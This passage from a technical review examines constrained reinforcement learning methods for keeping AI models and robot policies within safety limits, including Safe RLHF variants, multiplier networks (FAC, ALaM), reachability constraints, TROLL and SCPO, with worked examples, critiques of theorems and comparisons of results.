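| New classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |

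The fixed penalty added about 6 percentage points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. The new cost model alone added 11 points, so a more accurate measure of harm mattered more than the penalty alone, and the penalty worked better with the more accurate measure.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the full method had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. With λ fixed at 30, every response in one test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. The large weight that the theorem requires can therefore reduce helpfulness in practice, even though an exact penalty shouldn't penalise a policy that is within its limit.

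### Between the average and every response

Two other methods tighten the average limit without requiring every response to be safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a model's true average cost is higher than it appeared in training. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains with a safety margin, then uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. The chance of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, provided that sample averages are roughly normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as the held-out set. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, no returned model exceeded the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of no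 failures in 30 trials. But the bound applies only to the average, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given cost no more often than the reference does. This rules out offsetting a few very harmful responses with many harmless ones, but the comparison pools all prompts, so costs can still shift from one prompt to another. RAD also permits as many unsafe responses as the reference gives, and 45% of the reference's responses were unsafe in the experiments.

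The constraint RAD uses is weaker. It sorts both models' costs, compares them in order, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount, counting places where the new model is worse as zero. If the reference has costs of 0 and 5 and the new model has costs of −30 and 15, the average improvement is 15. This exceeds the required 10, even though the worst response has become more harmful. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes this outcome less likely. The learned cost model classified 97% of a 3-billion-parameter model's responses as safe with all the weight on the highest costs, 92% with equal weights, and 93% with Safe RLHF.

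## How is a separate multiplier learned for each state?

When states vary continuously, a table cannot hold a multiplier for each one. Researchers therefore train a multiplier network, a neural network that takes a state s and outputs its multiplier λ(s). Because the network gives similar states similar multipliers, it can output a multiplier even for a state that was not in its training data. This also makes the network hard to train, because correcting the multiplier for one state changes the multipliers of nearby states.

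### Feasible Actor-Critic

Ma and colleagues introduced the multiplier network for limits on expected future cost in 2021, in an algorithm called Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC). The natural Lagrangian adds up λ(s)(C(π, s) − d) over all feasible starting states. But the designer doesn't know which states are feasible, and a computer can't add up infinitely many terms. FAC instead averages over the starting states that actually occur:

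average over starting states s of [R(π, s) − λ(s)(C(π, s) − d)],

where R(π, s) is the expected discounted total reward of a run from s. This weights each limit by how often runs start in s, as the factor p(x) did for prompts. The weighting doesn't change which policies meet the limits, and samples are enough to estimate the average.

FAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. Two networks learn to predict future reward and a third predicts future cost. The policy shifts towards actions with a high predicted reward minus λ(s) times the predicted cost. The multiplier network's weights w then move in the direction

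average of (predicted future cost in s − d) ∇λ(s),

where ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to w. This tends to raise the multiplier where predicted cost is over the limit and lower it where there is slack. In the navigation tasks, the policy changes at every fourth step and the multiplier network at every twelfth. Ma and colleagues also hold off training the multiplier network until predicted cost is close to the limit, because otherwise training is unstable.

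In the theory, the limits apply to starting states, but the replay buffer contains states from every stage of a run. FAC therefore treats each stored state as a possible start and uses that state's own multiplier. Harm then has the same weight in a given state whichever run reached it, so a policy that sees only the current state can follow that weighting. But because FAC treats every stored state as a possible start, the problem it solves is not exactly the one the Lagrangian describes.

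### Can the multiplier identify hopeless states?

Ma and colleagues interpret the network's output as showing how safe each state is. As with prompts, a multiplier of zero means the limit is met with room to spare, one that settles at a positive value means the limit is just met, and one that keeps growing means the limit cannot be met.

A simplified braking task shows how well this works. A vehicle at speed v brakes at a constant rate a, at most 5 m/s², and its reward is −a². It has to stop within x metres, and its stopping distance is v²/(2a). The gentlest braking that suffices is a = v²/(2x). Setting the derivative of −a² − λ(v²/(2a) − x) to zero gives λ = 4a³/v². At 10 m/s, this gives:

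| Distance left | Braking needed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.005 |
| 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0.63 |
| Just over 10 m | 5 m/s² | 5 |
| 9 m | More than the brakes allow | Grows without bound |

The correct multiplier jumps from 5 to infinity at 10 metres. No network's output reaches infinity in a finite training run, so the designer needs a cutoff above which a multiplier counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues set their cutoff by comparing the average sizes of the reward and cost gradients, and arrived at 2 for their navigation tasks.

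A cutoff of 2 would wrongly classify a vehicle at 10 m/s with 12 metres left as hopeless. The vehicle can stop in time, but its multiplier is 2.9. The right cutoff also depends on speed. For a vehicle that can only just stop, the multiplier is 1.25 at 20 m/s and 20 at 5 m/s. A very high cutoff would avoid false alarms, but the multipliers of hopeless states would take longer to pass it.

Ma and colleagues show two test episodes. In one, a robot's multiplier rose above the cutoff as moving blocks came near, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier dropped once the blocks had moved on and was zero near the destination. They argue that predicted cost alone would be less informative, because a cost above the limit can mean either that the state is hopeless or that the policy needs to improve. The two episodes are plausible illustrations, but they can't show how often the map is right.

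### Do separate limits raise the reward?

With the same d, the best policy under separate limits earns at most as much reward as the best policy under an average limit, as the two-prompt example showed. Theorem 9 of the FAC paper states this inequality in reverse. The correct order also follows from Theorem 8 of the same paper, which states that if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the separate limits also meets the average one.

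The mistake is in the lemma that minimising a convex function f(x, y) over y leaves a concave function of x. A counterexample is f(x, y) = x² + y², whose minimum over y is x², which is convex. The proof needs concavity to compare the average over states with the value at the average state, and convexity reverses that comparison. The paper's third version, from June 2021, still contains the theorem.

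Many multipliers are more flexible than one, and Ma and colleagues explain the result by this flexibility. In the dual problem, however, this flexibility lowers an upper bound on reward.

The theorem's failure doesn't make FAC's measured results wrong. In two navigation tasks, Ma and colleagues compared FAC with single-multiplier versions of TRPO and PPO, two widely used learning algorithms. The agents were supposed to keep dangerous steps to at most 10% of the total.

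| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point robot, buttons | TRPO, one multiplier | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point robot, buttons | PPO, one multiplier | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car, goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car, goal | TRPO, one multiplier | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car, goal | PPO, one multiplier | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

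Here FAC earned less reward but was much safer, as one would expect from stricter limits. In the last row, the policy met the 10% limit on average but broke it in almost half of its episodes, which clearly shows the weakness of an average limit.

In three other tasks, where a simulated robot had to walk or run within a speed limit, FAC had the highest return of all the methods. For a two-legged walker, the return was 1,651 with FAC and 1,483 with TRPO, even though the TRPO policy exceeded the speed limit. This is possible because the ordering applies to the best policies, which training rarely finds. FAC was also built on a different algorithm from the other methods, so neither set of results isolates the effect of the multiplier network.

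### From total cost to the worst violation

FAC's navigation tasks assign a cost of 1 to a dangerous step and 0 to any other. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent learning from such a signal stops receiving penalties once it stops making dangerous moves, so it gradually loses its knowledge of where the danger is. They think this is why limits on expected future cost, including their own earlier ones, fail to eliminate violations.

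Safe Set Actor-Critic keeps the multiplier network but limits an energy function that rises before the system becomes unsafe. A simple energy function is the minimum safe distance, minus the current distance, plus the closing speed. If the minimum is 5 metres and an obstacle is 8 metres away, the energy is −3 for a stationary vehicle and 3 for one approaching at 6 m/s. Whenever the energy is above zero, the next action has to reduce it. A person must design the function, and a poor choice can rule out safe behaviour or permit unsafe behaviour.

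*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) removes most of this design work by limiting the worst violation still to come. Let h(s) measure how far state s is past the safety limit, so that a positive value is a violation. If a vehicle must stay 2 metres from others, h(s) is 2 minus the gap. A run with gaps of 10, 5, 1 and 6 metres has h values of −8, −3, 1 and −4. They sum to −14, but the largest is 1, so a limit of zero on the largest value rejects the run.

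Allowing zero violations would also rule out the same run. But the count of violations is zero both for a run that stays 1 centimetre inside the rule and for one that stays 10 metres inside it, whereas the worst value of h differs between them. The designer also doesn't have to choose a tolerance d.

If the next state s′ follows with certainty from s, the worst future value V(s) satisfies

V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)}.

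A network can learn V from pairs of consecutive states, much as other networks learn future reward. To make the estimates converge, Yu and colleagues train on a discounted version, (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}. Discounting can hide a small future violation. For example, if γ is 0.99, h(s) is −10 and V(s′) is 0.05, the result is about −0.05, which counts as safe.

As in FAC, the multiplier would grow without bound in states from which no policy is safe, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value. In those states, the policy is then trained almost entirely to reach the least unsafe outcome, with little weight on reward. They prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy if the predictions adapt fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but the method is mainly used with continuous ones.

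The first test of the method used a moving mass whose exact safe region is known. Its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5, and its acceleration can't exceed 0.5. At a velocity of 2, the mass needs 4 units of distance to stop, so it is safe only at position 1 or below. The safe region the network learned closely matched the numerical solution.

In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that lies partly outside the permitted altitudes. The trained policy followed the circle closely within the permitted band and stayed inside it. A policy with a limit on total cost followed the circle more closely but often broke the altitude limit. A policy based on an energy function stayed safe but only moved horizontally. The total-cost policy had a limit only on average cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from measuring the worst violation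 and how much from using separate multipliers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training, because it explores right up to the boundary of the safe region.

### Why multiplier networks oscillate

Ma and colleagues list oscillation among FAC's unsolved problems. Even a single multiplier lags behind the policy, as earlier examples showed. Zhang and colleagues argue that using a network to output the multipliers makes the problem worse, because gradient ascent on the network's weights is not the same as dual ascent on the multipliers.

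Let F(s) measure future violation from state s, with F(s) ≤ 0 as the limit. Dual ascent adds αF(s) to the multiplier of s and leaves other states alone. Ascent on the weights instead changes the multiplier of a state s′ by approximately

α · (average over s of F(s) ∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′)).

The dot product of the two gradients measures how strongly the network links s and s′. It is often large for similar states, whereas in a table it is zero for any two different states.

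Suppose states A and B both have a multiplier of 1. The dot product is 1 for each state with itself and 0.8 between the two. A is over its limit, with F = 1, and B has slack, with F = −0.5. With a step size of 1, and adding the two effects instead of averaging them, the updates are:

| State | Dual ascent | Ascent on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 |
| B | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.3 |

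B's multiplier rises when it should fall, and A's rises too little. The policy then becomes too cautious near the hazard and not cautious enough inside it. This is hard to avoid in the braking task, because the multiplier should jump at 10 metres and a network tends to smooth out the jump.

A second problem arises when the policy improves. Once a vehicle has learned to avoid a hazard, fewer training states are near it. Updates for other states can then erase the high multipliers that kept the vehicle away, so the vehicle returns to the hazard. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on.

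### A penalty that reacts at once

The method of Zhang and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), changes both the penalty and the way the network learns. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the penalty in a state is λF. ALaM replaces it with

[max(λ + ρF, 0)² − λ²] / (2ρ),

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of a quadratic term. Unless the state has a lot of slack, this equals λF + ρF²/2. Its slope with respect to F is max(λ + ρF, 0), so the effective weight on harm responds as soon as F changes, without waiting for the multiplier network.

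In the first speed example, the reward is 10v − v², the limit on v is 3, and the correct multiplier is 4. Ordinary dual ascent with a step size of 4 alternated forever between speeds of 5 and 1, but it converges when the quadratic term is added with ρ = 4. The best speed at λ = 0 is then 3.67. Repeatedly updating λ to max(λ + ρF, 0) gives 2.67, 3.56 and 3.85, while the speed falls to 3.22 and then 3.07. Each update multiplies the distance between λ and 4 by 2/(2 + ρ), so no value of ρ causes a cycle in this example.

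The quadratic term also helps when several policies tie. At λ = 4, the vehicle that could only drive at 1 or 5 scored 17 with any mixture of the two speeds. With the new penalty, only the mixture with an average harm of 3 still scores 17. Zhang and colleagues call this effect local convexity, meaning that near the solution, the problem has a single low point where the policy can settle.

A larger ρ corrects violations faster but makes the gradients larger and noisier. ALaM therefore raises ρ by 1% at a time, only while violations remain large, and never above 5.

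### Teaching the network a target

For the second change, ALaM first computes what the multiplier in each sampled state should become:

target(s) = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0).

This is the effective weight just used to train the policy. The network then learns to output the target by ordinary regression, which reduces the average squared difference between the two.

In the example with states A and B and ρ = 1, the targets are 2 and 0.5. The first regression step gives 1.6 and 1.3, as ascent on the weights does. But B's multiplier is now far above its target, so the next steps lower it. After five steps the multipliers are 1.84 and 0.83, and with more steps they approach 2 and 0.5.

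The correction works only if the target stays fixed during those steps. If the target were recomputed from the network's newest output at each step, regression would keep moving the weights in the same direction as ascent wherever the target is positive. The target is fixed in the theory, but the pseudocode doesn't specify whether it is. Each update in the pseudocode takes five small steps, so the network's output may move only part of the way to its target.

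Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any policy training converges to is also optimal. The theorem requires a network that can match every target exactly and a policy that is fully optimised in each round. It also assumes that total reward is a concave function of the policy and that future violation is a convex one. The earlier example of steering left or right around an obstacle breaks this assumption. Occupancy measures solve the problem for a single global limit, but Zhang and colleagues say that extending this to infinitely many limits is difficult.

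In the experiments, F is the expected discounted number of future violations, which can't be negative. With a limit of zero, the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, so multipliers could only rise. No policy could satisfy the constraint with slack either, so Slater's condition would fail, as it did for RePO with rectified costs.

In practice, ALaM relaxes the limit to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues say this is to avoid excessive caution, but it also allows multipliers to fall. With γ = 0.99, the relaxed limit permits a 10% chance of a single violation now, or one certain violation about 230 steps later, so meeting it no longer guarantees that every step is safe.

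### How well does ALaM work?

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs per task and four million steps per run. The simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary or run within a speed limit. ALaM used SAC as its learning algorithm, as did five of its seven competitors. Four of those five also use Lagrange multipliers:

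| Method | How it sets the penalty |
|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | One multiplier, dual ascent |
| SAC-LagNet | Multiplier network, as in FAC |
| SAC-PID | PID controller |
| ASAC | Earlier augmented Lagrangian method |

The fifth, SAC-FPI, updates the policy differently in safe and unsafe regions. The two competitors that did not use SAC were P3O, which uses an exact penalty, and CRPO.

Averaged over the tasks, ALaM had the highest return and was among the safest, with less variation than the other methods. The returns of SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet varied widely during training. SAC-PID and ASAC were steadier but often earned less. The methods differed most clearly on the button tasks, where SAC-Lag, P3O and CRPO broke the limits badly, while SAC-LagNet, SAC-PID and SAC-FPI were so cautious that they performed poorly.

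The paper presents these results as learning curves and one summary plot, with no table of returns or violations. The summary rescales each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. It therefore ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much safer ALaM is in practice.

Another experiment kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by ordinary gradient ascent. This version oscillated more, got less reward and was less safe than the full method. Training the network by regression therefore helps even with the quadratic penalty. SAC-LagNet uses the same learning algorithm as ALaM, so its results are better evidence of how multiplier networks compare with a single multiplier than FAC's tests are. A network trained by ordinary gradient ascent had no clear advantage over a single multiplier, so the training method matters at least as much as using a network.

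### Is the multiplier a measure of risk?

Zhang and colleagues describe ALaM's multipliers as well calibrated, based on maps of the network's output at different positions and speeds. In the goal task, ALaM gives faster robots higher multipliers around the hazards, because they need more room to brake, and lower ones inside the hazards, because they leave sooner. SAC-LagNet's multipliers become uniformly high at high speed. In the circle task, the map of ALaM's multipliers is symmetrical for a stationary robot and shifts to the right for one moving right.

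These patterns make physical sense, but the maps don't test calibration, which normally means that predicted risks match observed frequencies. A multiplier also shouldn't equal a probability of harm, because it depends partly on how much reward the agent gives up to meet the limit. In the braking example, vehicles that could only just stop had multipliers from 1.25 to 20.

Inside hazards, the multiplier does not settle at a fixed value. A robot in a hazard has a violation at the current step, so F is at least 1 whatever the robot does next and cannot meet the limit of 0.1. The multiplier's target therefore rises with every update, and the multiplier depends on how long training has lasted and how far F exceeds the limit. Faster robots have lower values there because their multipliers have grown more slowly.

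### An exact multiplier for every token

For some limits, each multiplier can be computed directly, without training a network. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It limits how much the model may change in one update, to keep training stable rather than to prevent harm. For each token of a response, the KL divergence between the new and old next-token probabilities must not exceed ε.

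If the new probabilities break this limit, TROLL replaces them with the closest ones that meet it. The Lagrangian gives a formula much like the one for π_λ:

π(token) ∝ exp[(η log π_old(token) + log π_new(token)) / (η + 1)],

where η is the multiplier for that position in the response. It is zero if the new probabilities already meet the limit. As η grows, the result approaches the old probabilities.

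Suppose there are two possible tokens, and an update raises the probability of the first from 50% to 90%, a divergence of 0.37. If ε is 0.13, the solution is η = 1, which gives the first token a probability of 75%. At another position, an update from 50% to 60% has a divergence of only 0.02, so η is zero and the update is left unchanged.

TROLL finds η by minimising a convex function of one variable, which takes a few rounds of narrowing an interval. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even this would take a lot of computation, so TROLL keeps at most the 64 most likely tokens. On average, 5 to 10 tokens account for 99.999% of the probability.

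This works because both sets of probabilities are known. A vehicle's future harm depends on states it hasn't reached and on what the policy will do there, so its multiplier can't come from a formula for the current state alone. Shared weights are still partly a problem for TROLL, because the corrected probabilities meet the limit at every token but the model's own output may not. A further penalty therefore pulls the output towards the corrected values.

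Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping, the usual method, which ignores further gains once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with several learning algorithms. With GRPO, the success rate on held-out problems was 64.0% under clipping and 69.1% under TROLL. With GSPO, it collapsed to 0% under clipping but reached 70.6% under TROLL. TROLL didn't do better in every comparison. The two methods restrained about the same number of tokens, so TROLL's advantage doesn't come just from restraining more of them.

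### State-wise limits without a multiplier network

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the multiplier network by turning the limits for all steps into a single limit for the run. Its method, SCPO, adds the highest cost so far to the policy's input. At each step, it counts only the amount by which the new cost exceeds that maximum. If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, the counted amounts are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, the highest cost in the run.

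A limit on the highest cost thus becomes a limit on a sum, which existing methods can handle. SCPO restricts how far the policy may move in each update and uses a bound on how much the expected maximum cost can rise within that distance. If every update could be solved exactly, each new policy would meet the limit on the expected maximum. When the updates rely on estimates from samples, some have no solution, and SCPO then takes a step that only reduces cost.

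The sum is also hard for a network to predict. Every amount after the highest cost of a run is zero, so the network trains mostly on zeros. SCPO discards many of these zeros in training, which improved both reward and safety in a drone task.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods on simulated robots, with the cost limit set to zero. SCPO brought the cost close to zero, but the other methods, including a version of FAC built on TRPO, did not. This is evidence against FAC at a limit of zero, where no policy can have a cost below the limit and multipliers can only rise. It is weaker evidence about FAC at the looser limits its designers tested.

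SCPO's guarantee applies to the highest cost in each run, averaged over runs. If the limit is 0.5, half of the runs can have a highest cost of 1 as long as the other half have no cost.

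## When do varying multipliers exist, and do they hold for unseen cases?

Training a multiplier network assumes that every state has a finite multiplier, and that multipliers learned from some cases are right for others. Theorems about supervised learning, where a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, show when these assumptions hold. The theorems mostly apply to chatbots with a limit for each prompt, but not to a vehicle with one policy and a limit on future cost from each starting state, because strong duality can fail in that case.

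### One speed for every road

*Everywhere Learning*, by Boero and colleagues, gives an example where a multiplier becomes infinite even though the limits are easy to meet. We can restate it for a vehicle that must use a single speed v on all roads. The reward is −(v − 2)², which is highest at a speed of 2. Each road has a safe speed x between 1 and 2, and v must not exceed x on any road. The best allowed speed is therefore 1, for a reward of −1.

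If the vehicle could choose a different speed for each road, it would drive at x, and the multiplier for that road would be 2(2 − x), which is at most 2. With a single speed, loosening the limits on the slowest roads raises the reward at a rate of 2 per unit, and loosening the other limits has no effect.

The weight on each limit in the Lagrangian is p(x)λ(x), where p(x) is the probability of x. In this example, the whole weight of 2 is on x = 1. But if safe speeds vary continuously, a road with a safe speed of exactly 1 has probability zero, so λ(1) would have to be infinite. The correct weights are then a measure, which assigns a weight to each set of roads and can put all the weight on a single point.

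A version of Slater's condition guarantees that such a measure exists. If some model meets every limit with a margin of at least m, the total weight is at most the reward lost by using this model, divided by m. For example, a speed of 0.9 has a margin of 0.1 and a reward of −1.21, a loss of 0.21, so the total weight is at most 0.21/0.1 = 2.1. This bounds the total weight but not the multiplier at any one point.

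### Learning from a sample of limits

A designer can impose limits only on the sample of roads they see. The vehicle then drives at the lowest safe speed in that sample. Boero and colleagues require a learnable problem to have a sample size that works for every distribution of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model must come within ε of the best allowed objective and meet the limit on at least a share 1 − ε of new cases. The model may therefore violate a limit meant to hold everywhere on a small share of cases, by any amount.

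The next table compares two distributions of roads. In the first, slow roads are common, with safe speeds spread evenly between 1 and 2. In the second, slow roads are rare. The share with a safe speed below 1 + t is e^(1 − 1/t), so about one road in 8,100 has a safe speed below 1.1. The figures in the table are medians over random samples.

| Roads sampled | Slow roads | Speed chosen | Reward above the best allowed | Roads where the speed is unsafe |
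|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Common | 1.007 | 0.014 | 0.7% |
| 100 | Rare | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Common | 1.0000007 | 0.000001 | 0.00007% |
| 1,000,000 | Rare | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.00007% |

The failure occurs because the sample misses the slowest roads. A distribution can make these roads as rare as we like, so no sample size works for every distribution. Poor estimates of averages don't explain the failure, since the reward is the same on every road and the sample average of v − x approaches its true value at the usual rate of 1/√N for N samples.

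The share of unsafe roads falls just as quickly in both cases, but when slow roads are rare, the vehicle can still exceed the safe speed by up to 0.07 after a million samples. This excess speed matters more to a designer who fears rare but severe failures than the reward being too high.

This problem would be learnable under an earlier definition from Chamon and Ribeiro's *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), which requires the objective to be at most ε worse than the best allowed value but lets it be any amount better. They proved that, under this definition, adding limits never makes a learnable class of models unlearnable. Boero and colleagues also restrict how much better the objective may be, because a model that ignores unsampled limits can earn more reward than any safe model.

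Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, used the stricter definition, but only for limits on averages, and found that sampling can cause errors there too. In one example, the better of two models meets two average limits exactly. Noise in the sample almost always pushes one of the averages over its limit, so the designer rejects the better model however much data there is. Slater's condition fails here because neither model has any slack on one of the limits.

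### Bounded and capped multipliers

The single-speed problem becomes learnable if the multipliers have a common bound. Let ζ₀ be the largest error, over all models in the class, in estimating the average objective from the sample, and let ζ be the same for the average cost. If no multiplier exceeds Γ, Boero and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the dual value computed from the sample differs from the true one by at most

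2ζ₀ + Γζ.

The Lagrangian is an average, and multipliers of at most Γ magnify the error in estimating costs by a factor of at most Γ. The bound on the multipliers also limits the influence of rare regions. If Γ is 10, a region with 0.1% of the data has a total weight of at most 0.01.

A designer can enforce the bound by capping the multipliers at Γ. As we saw with prompts, this is equivalent to allowing each limit to be exceeded with a penalty of Γ per unit. Exceeding a limit by u changes the Lagrangian by (λ − Γ)u. If λ is at most Γ, a positive u cannot increase the Lagrangian. If λ is larger, the Lagrangian grows without bound as u increases, so minimising over λ in the dual problem excludes such values.

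With a cap of 18, the vehicle drives at 1.1 if slow roads are common and exceeds the safe speed on 10% of roads. The multiplier is 18 on those roads and zero on the rest. If slow roads are rare, the vehicle drives at 1.28 and exceeds the safe speed on 8% of roads, but by as much as 0.28. The cap makes the problem learnable by weakening the protection on the slowest roads, and it weakens it more when those roads are rare. Lowering the cap reduces the sampling error but increases the size of the violations.

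### Why these theorems assume convex losses

For limits on averages, strong duality can hold even if the losses are not convex. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, prove this when Slater's condition holds, no single input has positive probability, and any two models can be combined by using one on some inputs and the other on the rest. Such combinations can then produce any average between those of the two models, as choosing between the models at random would.

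Splicing doesn't help when every input has its own limit. Under an average limit, mixing speeds of 1 and 5 closed the two-speed vehicle's duality gap. If harm must stay within 3 on each road, the vehicle can't use speed 5 at all, and the gap remains. *Everywhere Learning* therefore assumes that the losses are convex functions of the model's output. A chatbot meets this assumption because its expected cost is linear in the response probabilities and its KL penalty is convex.

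Neural networks add a further error because a single network usually can't represent a mixture of two networks of the same size. Boero and colleagues bound the resulting duality gap in terms of how closely a single network can match such a mixture, weighted by the average multiplier. More data doesn't remove this error, but a larger network may reduce it.

Even with a small duality gap, dual training may not return a good model. For neural networks, the theorem in *Everywhere Learning* guarantees only that at least one of the models optimal for the learned multipliers is close to optimal for the constrained problem and meets nearly all limits. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) studies the same difficulty for average limits. Without convexity, the multipliers determine only a blend of the costs of several near-optimal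 models, and training returns one of those models, as could happen with the two-speed vehicle.

### A test on coding workflows

Boero and colleagues tested separate limits on a prediction task. A neural network had to predict whether a workflow of several language-model agents would succeed at a programming problem, given the workflow's structure and the problem's text. The problems came from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval.

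The network minimised its average prediction loss while keeping the loss on each example within a limit. Boero and colleagues compared this with minimising the average loss alone and with capping the multipliers at 1, using ten random seeds for each method.

With uncapped separate limits, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5, which means that the network gave the correct answer a probability above 22%. It could still be wrong, but it was rarely confident in a wrong answer. Training on the average alone gave lower losses on easy examples.

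Compared with training on the average, the capped version reduced the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, so most of the increase in loss came from less confident predictions that were still correct.

HumanEval examples also received larger multipliers. In the two-prompt example, a prompt's multiplier didn't depend on how common the prompt was, because the policy could answer each prompt separately. Here all examples share one network, so a rare kind of example may need a larger multiplier to influence it enough.

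### Learning the multiplier as a function

A method that stores one multiplier per training example has no multiplier for a new example. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro train a second network to output λ(z) for any example z. They use essentially the same regression procedure as ALaM and cap the multipliers at Γ.

They prove that, with high probability, the dual value found this way differs from the true one by at most

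Bν + ζ₀ + Γζ.

| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| Bν | The multiplier network can't represent the true multipliers exactly. ν is the average difference for the best possible network, and B is the largest possible constraint loss |
| ζ₀ | The sample gives an inexact estimate of the average objective |
| Γζ | The sample gives an inexact estimate of the costs, and the multipliers magnify the error |

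Because ν is an average, a network that smooths out a sudden jump in the multiplier, as in the braking task, adds little error if few examples are near the jump. But no bounded function can represent a multiplier concentrated on a single point.

A further theorem converts this error, call it Δ, into a bound on how far the trained model exceeds its limits. If the main network can represent mixtures exactly, the average excess on new cases is at most

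M√(2(Δ + ζ₀)/k) + ζ,

where M is how fast the losses can change with the model's output and k is the minimum curvature of the objective. Because of the square root, reducing the first term tenfold requires reducing Δ + ζ₀ a hundredfold. The theorem also bounds only the average excess. An average of 0.01 still allows 1% of cases to exceed their limits by 1.

The learned multipliers also still indicate how much tighter limits worsen the best achievable objective, with some further error. Tightening the limits by u(z) worsens it by at least the average of λ(z)u(z), minus an error that depends partly on how well the multiplier network generalises from its own training sample. A larger multiplier network can match the true multipliers more closely, but it needs more data to generalise.

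These theorems assume exact optimisation, convex losses and the existence of a model that meets every limit by some margin. The experiments used neural networks trained for a limited time, so they test the method more than the theorems.

### Do the learned multipliers carry over?

Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro tried the method on four tasks. A handwritten-digit classifier had to score the correct digit above each of the nine others by a set margin on 60,000 images. In a workflow task like the one above, the prediction loss had to stay within 0.1 on each of 24,489 examples. A small Llama model had to forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors while retaining its other knowledge. A network controlling a simulated power grid had to stay within hundreds of physical limits for each pattern of demand.

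On the digit and workflow tasks, the multiplier network produced almost the same main model as separately stored multipliers. On the forgetting task, both methods met nearly all the limits. The model with learned multipliers stayed slightly closer to the original on the material it was supposed to retain (a divergence of 0.084, compared with 0.106).

The power-grid results were worse. The average violation was 2.70% of the allowed range with learned multipliers and 0.49% with stored ones. The learned multipliers also gave a generating cost 3.63% below the optimum, which is possible only by breaking limits. *Learning Samples Importance* calls this result competitive, but two other methods in the same comparison had average violations of 1.05% and 1.34%.

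To test whether the multipliers hold for unseen cases, they left some examples out of the multiplier network's training and compared its outputs on those examples with multipliers from a separate training run. In the table, detection is the chance that a limit that restricts the model gets a higher multiplier than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.50. The rank correlation measures how well the network orders all the multipliers, with 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing.

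| Task | Limits that restrict the model | Detection | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Power grid | 5% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Forgetting | 80% | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Workflows | 54% | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The network was good at detecting which limits mattered in three of the four tasks, but poor at ranking the multipliers by size. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro attribute the low correlations to the many multipliers close to zero, whose order is mostly noise. This explanation is plausible for digits and the power grid, but less so for workflows, where more than half of the limits restrict the model.

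They also retrained the digit classifier with added constraints from examples held out of the multiplier network's training. The objective worsened more when the added examples had higher predicted multipliers, whereas random sets of examples had a nearly constant effect. One example with a high multiplier was a seven that looked like a one. The same test on workflows showed a weaker trend.

The detection test hid examples only from the multiplier network. The main model trained on all of them. In the workflow and power-grid tasks, the multiplier network also took the main model's internal representation as input, so the hidden examples may have influenced it indirectly. The table therefore shows that multipliers can carry over to examples the main model trained on, but not that they are correct for entirely new examples or that the main model would stay within its limits on them.

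### When one policy serves every starting state

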